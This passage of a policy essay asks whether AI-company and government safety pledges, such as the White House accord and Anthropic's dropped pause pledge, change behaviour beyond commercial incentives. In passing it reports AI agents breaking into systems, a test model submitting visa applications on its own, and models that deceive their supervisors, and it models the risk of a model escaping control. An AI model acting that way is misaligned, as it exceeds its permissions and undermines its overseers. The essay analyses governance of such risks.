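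Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small start-up would face no new duties until it became a serious competitor. He also wants to let states pass stricter laws, and to keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they followed the rules. A company that only wanted protection would have little reason to ask for either. But the critics are right that the duties would take effect just as a new rival was catching up.

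The waiting period fits their theory less well. A wait of 60 to 90 days does the most harm to the company whose newest model is furthest ahead, because its rivals can use the time to catch up. The rule would therefore hurt Anthropic more than the others if it leads, but help it if it has fallen behind, as one critic suggests. Chinese developers would gain either way, because an American law would not apply to them.

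The cost test can also quantify the critics' theory. Suppose the proposed law would raise Anthropic's value by 1%, or $14.2 billion. A delay with a net cost of $0.78 billion would then pay for itself if it made the law at least 5.5 percentage points more likely. That would be a large effect to expect from one delay, since the German article notes that the proposal has no bill and no sponsor in Congress, and President Trump had already dismissed Amodei's September call to slow down.

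Amodei's broader answer is a "Race to the Top". He writes that a company can show by example that responsible practices are possible, and that others will copy them because they compete for the same staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He says a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers and the media.

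If he is right, responsible practices help Anthropic to hire, which is a commercial benefit. The better the race works, the less Anthropic and the rivals that copy it do beyond what they would do for commercial reasons. The race might still make the whole industry safer, but it would do so by raising the commercial baseline, with no need for a pledge.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) describes the policy as inspired by safety standards in American biology laboratories.

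Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.0, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The leading American developers are so close together that the condition for a pause may rarely be met, depending on what counts as a significant lead.

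Other developers have also weakened their promises to stop. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index found four companies that had done so. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, has analysed related clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones.

The argument for such a clause is that careful behaviour achieves little if somebody else is careless. This is true of only some dangers. For example, refusing to help with cyberattacks prevents little harm if criminals can use a rival's model, and the same applies to restricted releases.

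But suppose the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control. A careless company, B, has a 10% chance of such an accident, and company A has a 2% chance without strong safeguards or a 1% chance with them. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 11.8% when A relaxes its safeguards and 10.9% when it keeps them. A's safeguards therefore remove 0.9 percentage points of risk, compared with 1 point if B didn't exist. A clause that relaxes every safeguard because of one careless rival gives up safeguards that would still reduce the risk.

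Such clauses also weaken a promise when it could add the most. A developer loses little by being careful when its rivals are careful too, so its commercial baseline is fairly high. The baseline falls when a rival cuts corners, and a firm promise could then keep the developer more careful than commercial reasons alone would. If a clause cancels the promise at that point, the developer is free to do whatever is profitable.

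A promise to delay training only if rivals do the same can still change behaviour if it leads the rivals to join. Two developers may each be unwilling to delay for six weeks alone but willing to sign an agreement to delay together. Each then loses less by delaying, because neither falls behind the other. The agreement works only if each can check that the other has stopped, and a third company that hasn't signed can ruin it by continuing to train. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was holding back its next training run.

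Amodei gives a similar reason for rejecting a complete halt. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade it.

### A delay without a pledge

Nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it postponed its training run. The case resembles a wind farm that its owner builds even after a regulator refuses it credits. If the promise had still been in force, supporters would surely have said it caused the delay, because the delay would have come after the promise.

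The promise may have had some influence even after Anthropic dropped it. People who joined the company because of its policy still work there, and a Responsible Scaling Officer now approves risk assessments before larger training runs. Amodei had also called in September for the industry to slow down, so continuing at full speed would have been embarrassing. But he did not promise a delay. Anthropic committed that month only to admitting outside evaluators, and thezvi took the October prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down on its own.

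The delay most likely happened because managers wanted the extra security, believed in the cause and thought they could accept losing six weeks. The old promise was not necessary for a delay of this length. It may have been necessary for a longer one, since it covered the harder case in which safeguards remain inadequate while a rival pulls ahead. Nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do in that case.

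January will be a small test. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied, but it has not published what would satisfy it. If a competitor releases a much stronger model in December and Anthropic starts training on schedule, outsiders won't know whether it did so because the safeguards were ready or because it was worried about its sales. A pledge could go beyond what Anthropic would do for commercial reasons if the company named the repairs it must finish, let an outside evaluator confirm them, and agreed to wait for that confirmation whatever its rivals released.

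## Outside auditors and pledges by governments

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to let an outsider check their safety controls. President Trump signed it with them. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" here means AI in general, because Trump prefers that name. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

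### The wording

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. The companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Each company must also "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
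2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets faults fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that repairs happen.

The signatories also agreed to meet and set common standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they did not choose a common auditor or a single testing method. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or to wait for them before releasing a model.

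The auditor only has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are adequate. If a company intends its monitoring to catch half of all break-ins and it does catch half, the company passes.

The signatories gave a partly commercial reason for the promised work. They wrote that each company should develop its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", and they called the controls critical "regardless of whether this is required of companies". If they meant that, the companies would have done some of the work for commercial reasons without the pledge.

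### What the companies already did or owed

| Promise in the accord | Existing practice, promise or law | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | All six had signed an earlier safety pledge, and OpenAI and Anthropic already monitored their agents | Little, except at companies that test poorly |
| Internal checking team | Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and listed companies check their financial controls | A separate check on safety controls where a company had none |
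| Outside auditor | Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged evaluators, and Illinois will require audits from 2028 | Audits at the other four companies before 2028 |
| Board committee | Listed companies have audit committees, and OpenAI has a safety committee | A committee responsible for safety at the other five |

The internal controls add the least, because all six companies had already signed the White House or Seoul commitments. The clause on hacking is newer, but developers already had commercial reasons to follow it after the recent break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

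Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged earlier in September to place independent evaluators inside their companies. An embedded evaluator works alongside a developer's staff for months and can examine a model before anyone outside has used it, while an auditor usually comes at intervals to check whether the company followed its own procedures. The accord accepts either, so the two companies could meet its provision for an outside auditor with evaluators they had already promised to admit.

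As with testing before release, the fees matter much less than a possible launch delay. Evaluators inside the company could also leak its secrets. The result of the cost test therefore depends much more on the terms of access than on the number of evaluators.

Illinois has enacted a law that will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Suppose each of the six signatories has one audit a year from 2027 to 2030, for a total of 24. If the Illinois law covers all six, it accounts for the 18 audits from 2028 onwards. Of the six audits in 2027, two are at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose own evaluators would probably have done similar work. The accord might have added the other four, though the two at Google and Meta are doubtful because both companies had already let METR examine their internal models in early 2026. If a court or Congress overturned the Illinois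 law, another 12 audits would count as possible additions (three more years at the same four companies).

The board committee resembles the audit committee of independent directors that American rules already require listed companies to have. The rules also require these companies to hire an outside auditor for their accounts. Reuters' December report *Des responsables de l'administration américaine ont rencontré jeudi les signataires de l'accord* (2026) shows stock symbols beside every signatory except OpenAI, which set up a safety and security committee of its board in 2024.

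Directors can also have duties beyond financial reporting. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. The directors of an AI company that ignored dangerous models might face a similar lawsuit. But such cases are hard to win, and a financial audit committee may know very little about models that deceive their supervisors. Requiring a committee to receive safety reports therefore goes somewhat further than existing duties.

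So two items still add something substantial: outside audits at up to four companies during 2027, and board committees responsible for safety at five. The internal checking team may add something too, but outsiders know too little about how the companies divide this work to tell. All of this would still need to be checked against commercial motives, since after a summer of break-ins a company might have hired an auditor just to reassure customers and insurers.

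Amazon and Microsoft train their own models but didn't sign the accord, so an analyst can compare them with the signatories. The accord probably made little difference if both hire outside auditors on the same schedule as the signatories, but it may have mattered if neither does. Two companies make a very small comparison group, though, and they may feel some of the same pressure, since the signatories wrote that "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" should adopt the controls.

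### Carrying out the accord

The accord had no dates when the companies signed it. On 4 October Trump announced a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the group adopted its charter in mid-October. Citing a State Department spokesman, Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the group's first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications.

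Officials and the six companies set deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives them as follows:

| Deadline | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls |
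| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet and review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or doesn't. But the first reviews seem likely to be shallow, because an auditor hired on the last permitted day would have 19 working days before the end of January. The auditor may also have no agreed standards to audit against, because the minimum standards aren't due until the committee's deadline for meeting.

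Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding, and a missed deadline carries no stated penalty. A company that meets a deadline could also get credit for the same work under other commitments. If Anthropic hires one team of evaluators, it can cite that team under its own September pledge, under the accord and, from 2028, possibly under the Illinois law. Carbon regulators call the similar problem in their field double counting, and they try to prevent it by letting only one party claim each tonne.

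### When a state makes the pledge

Governments have long promised things that would happen anyway. Under the Kyoto Protocol, Russia agreed to keep its average emissions from 2008 to 2012 no higher than in 1990. Its emissions had already fallen by about a third after Soviet industry collapsed, so it could keep the promise without doing anything. Critics called Russia's surplus emission allowances "hot air", because it could sell them to countries that would then emit more.

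A government can do the same with AI by promising what companies within its borders already do. The baseline for its pledge should therefore be what those companies would do without it. Suppose a country's three developers would do 40, 30 and 10 staff-weeks of outside testing a year without a pledge, or 80 in total. The table compares three pledges their government might make.

| Government's pledge | Testing without it | Testing with it | Additional |
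|---|---|---|---|
| Our developers will do 80 staff-weeks between them | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Each developer will do at least 30 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Public testers will do 60 | 80 | 125 | 45 |

The second pledge affects only the weakest developer, which goes from 10 weeks to 30. The third adds 45 weeks, not 60, because the example assumes developers hire private testers for 15 fewer weeks once the government offers its own. An analyst also has to ask what the government would have done without the pledge, because a security agency might have tested models for cyberattacks anyway to protect its own networks.

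The peer-practice test barely works for states. The companies in the Future of Life Institute's index come from only three countries, so an analyst testing an American pledge has two peers, China and France, and every American pledge would pass the CDM formula automatically. Adding Canada, where Cohere is based, and the United Arab Emirates, where G42 is based, would make four peers, but a practice would count as common only if all four shared it. These countries also differ so much in law and in the strength of their developers that an analyst could treat almost any of those differences as an essential distinction.

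A country's own firms are the right baseline for a pledge about what those firms will do. But a state with a large market can also regulate companies based elsewhere. None of the accord's six signatories, for example, has its headquarters in Illinois. For a law, an analyst should therefore measure the change at every company it covers.

### What a government can add

The accord consists mostly of promises by companies. None of its four layers commits the government to pay for anything, test a model or punish a company that breaks its promises. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as a continuation of self-regulation. Trump's signature may have persuaded a reluctant company to join, but the companies are responsible for carrying out the accord.

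In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November and later the AI Security Institute. Its staff have tested models from Anthropic and other developers before release. Developers might have paid private testers for some of this work, but they had little commercial reason to build up a group of specialists who answer to someone else. Public funding doesn't guarantee access to models, however, and the institute had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

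The Illinois audits would be required by law, so a developer couldn't lawfully skip one when a rival is about to launch, as it could with a voluntary audit. If the requirement takes effect as planned and Illinois enforces it, the audits will take place even in years when the company would rather avoid them.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 goes partly beyond what companies were already doing. According to PPC Land (2026), it set up a clearinghouse for cybersecurity information, expanded government hiring and created a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. The government itself provides the clearinghouse and the staff. The review is less new, because Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in August 2024 to give a federal institute early access to their models, but it could add more at developers without such an agreement.

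Anthropic called the June order "an important step", and OpenAI and Google reacted similarly (Fortune, 2026). Companies seldom praise something that burdens them heavily, so their welcome is mild evidence that the order required little they wouldn't have done anyway. They also stood to gain from it. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the government promises to protect American intellectual property from theft.

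Whether the June order counts as an addition also depends on the date used as the baseline. In January 2025 Trump revoked an order by his predecessor, Joe Biden, that required developers to report safety test results to the government. The voluntary review added to what was in place in May 2026, but it was weaker than the mandatory reporting in force in 2024. A government that cancels a rule and later introduces a weaker one shouldn't get full credit for the new one.

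### The case for restating current practice

A pledge can be worth making even if it changes nothing at the leading companies, partly because it may change what the laggards do. xAI received a D- for risk assessment in the 2026 index, so it would have to change more than Anthropic to meet the same terms. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains how the accord could also affect companies that never signed. Customers may copy its terms into contracts, government buyers may require them, and insurers and courts may come to treat them as reasonable care.

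A written promise can also stop a company from abandoning a practice later. Arnold & Porter warn that a signatory that breaks its commitments might face lawsuits for deceptive practices, or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if it is a listed company and has misled investors. Suppose an audit costs a developer $5 million a year and builds customer trust worth $8 million. The developer would keep the audit even without a pledge. Then a rival speeds up, and the delay caused by the audit raises its cost to $12 million. Without a pledge, the developer would drop the audit and be $4 million better off. But if breaking a pledge carries a 5% chance of a $200 million loss, the expected penalty is $10 million, so a developer that has made one keeps the audit.

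This protection depends on how specific the pledge's wording is. A regulator could easily show that a company had no auditor, but would struggle to show that its controls weren't "robust". A government's promise may be even weaker, since the next president can ignore it, much as Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

A pledge that restates an existing practice can also make that practice visible to outsiders. If the signatories published their auditors' first reports in early 2027, outsiders would have a record of what each company did before the Illinois audits began, and could use it to measure what the law changed. King and Lenox had this kind of earlier record for chemical plants, but AI has lacked one. The accord doesn't require publication, however, so this benefit depends on whether the companies choose to publish.

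### Credit for no change

One objection is that such pledges earn companies praise, and perhaps political favours, for what they already do. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the technology the labs are building. If a company was already doing everything it promised, people learn something about it from the pledge but are no safer.

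Unlike a worthless carbon credit, a worthless AI pledge does harm only if it makes someone less vigilant, for example if legislators drop a bill or customers stop asking questions. Crowell & Moring note that the White House endorsed self-policing while calls for regulation were growing. The signatories themselves wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. But it is hard to show that the accord displaced a law, because Trump had opposed new limits on AI before anyone signed it. The accord may have prevented little regulation because no federal law was close to passing.

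A pledge to continue existing practices can be useful even if most of them would have continued without it. Suppose companies promise to continue ten practices, and each has a 20% chance of disappearing within five years without the pledge and a 10% chance with it. On average, the pledge preserves one practice, which may well justify the effort of writing it, but a government that claims credit for all ten overstates the effect tenfold.

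Governments could reduce this problem by publishing one list of practices that companies promise to keep and another of changes they promise to make. Both lists would show each company's current level of practice on every item. Companies would have little reason to object if their practice is as good as they say. A company should get credit for an item on the first list only if it keeps the practice after comparable companies have dropped it.
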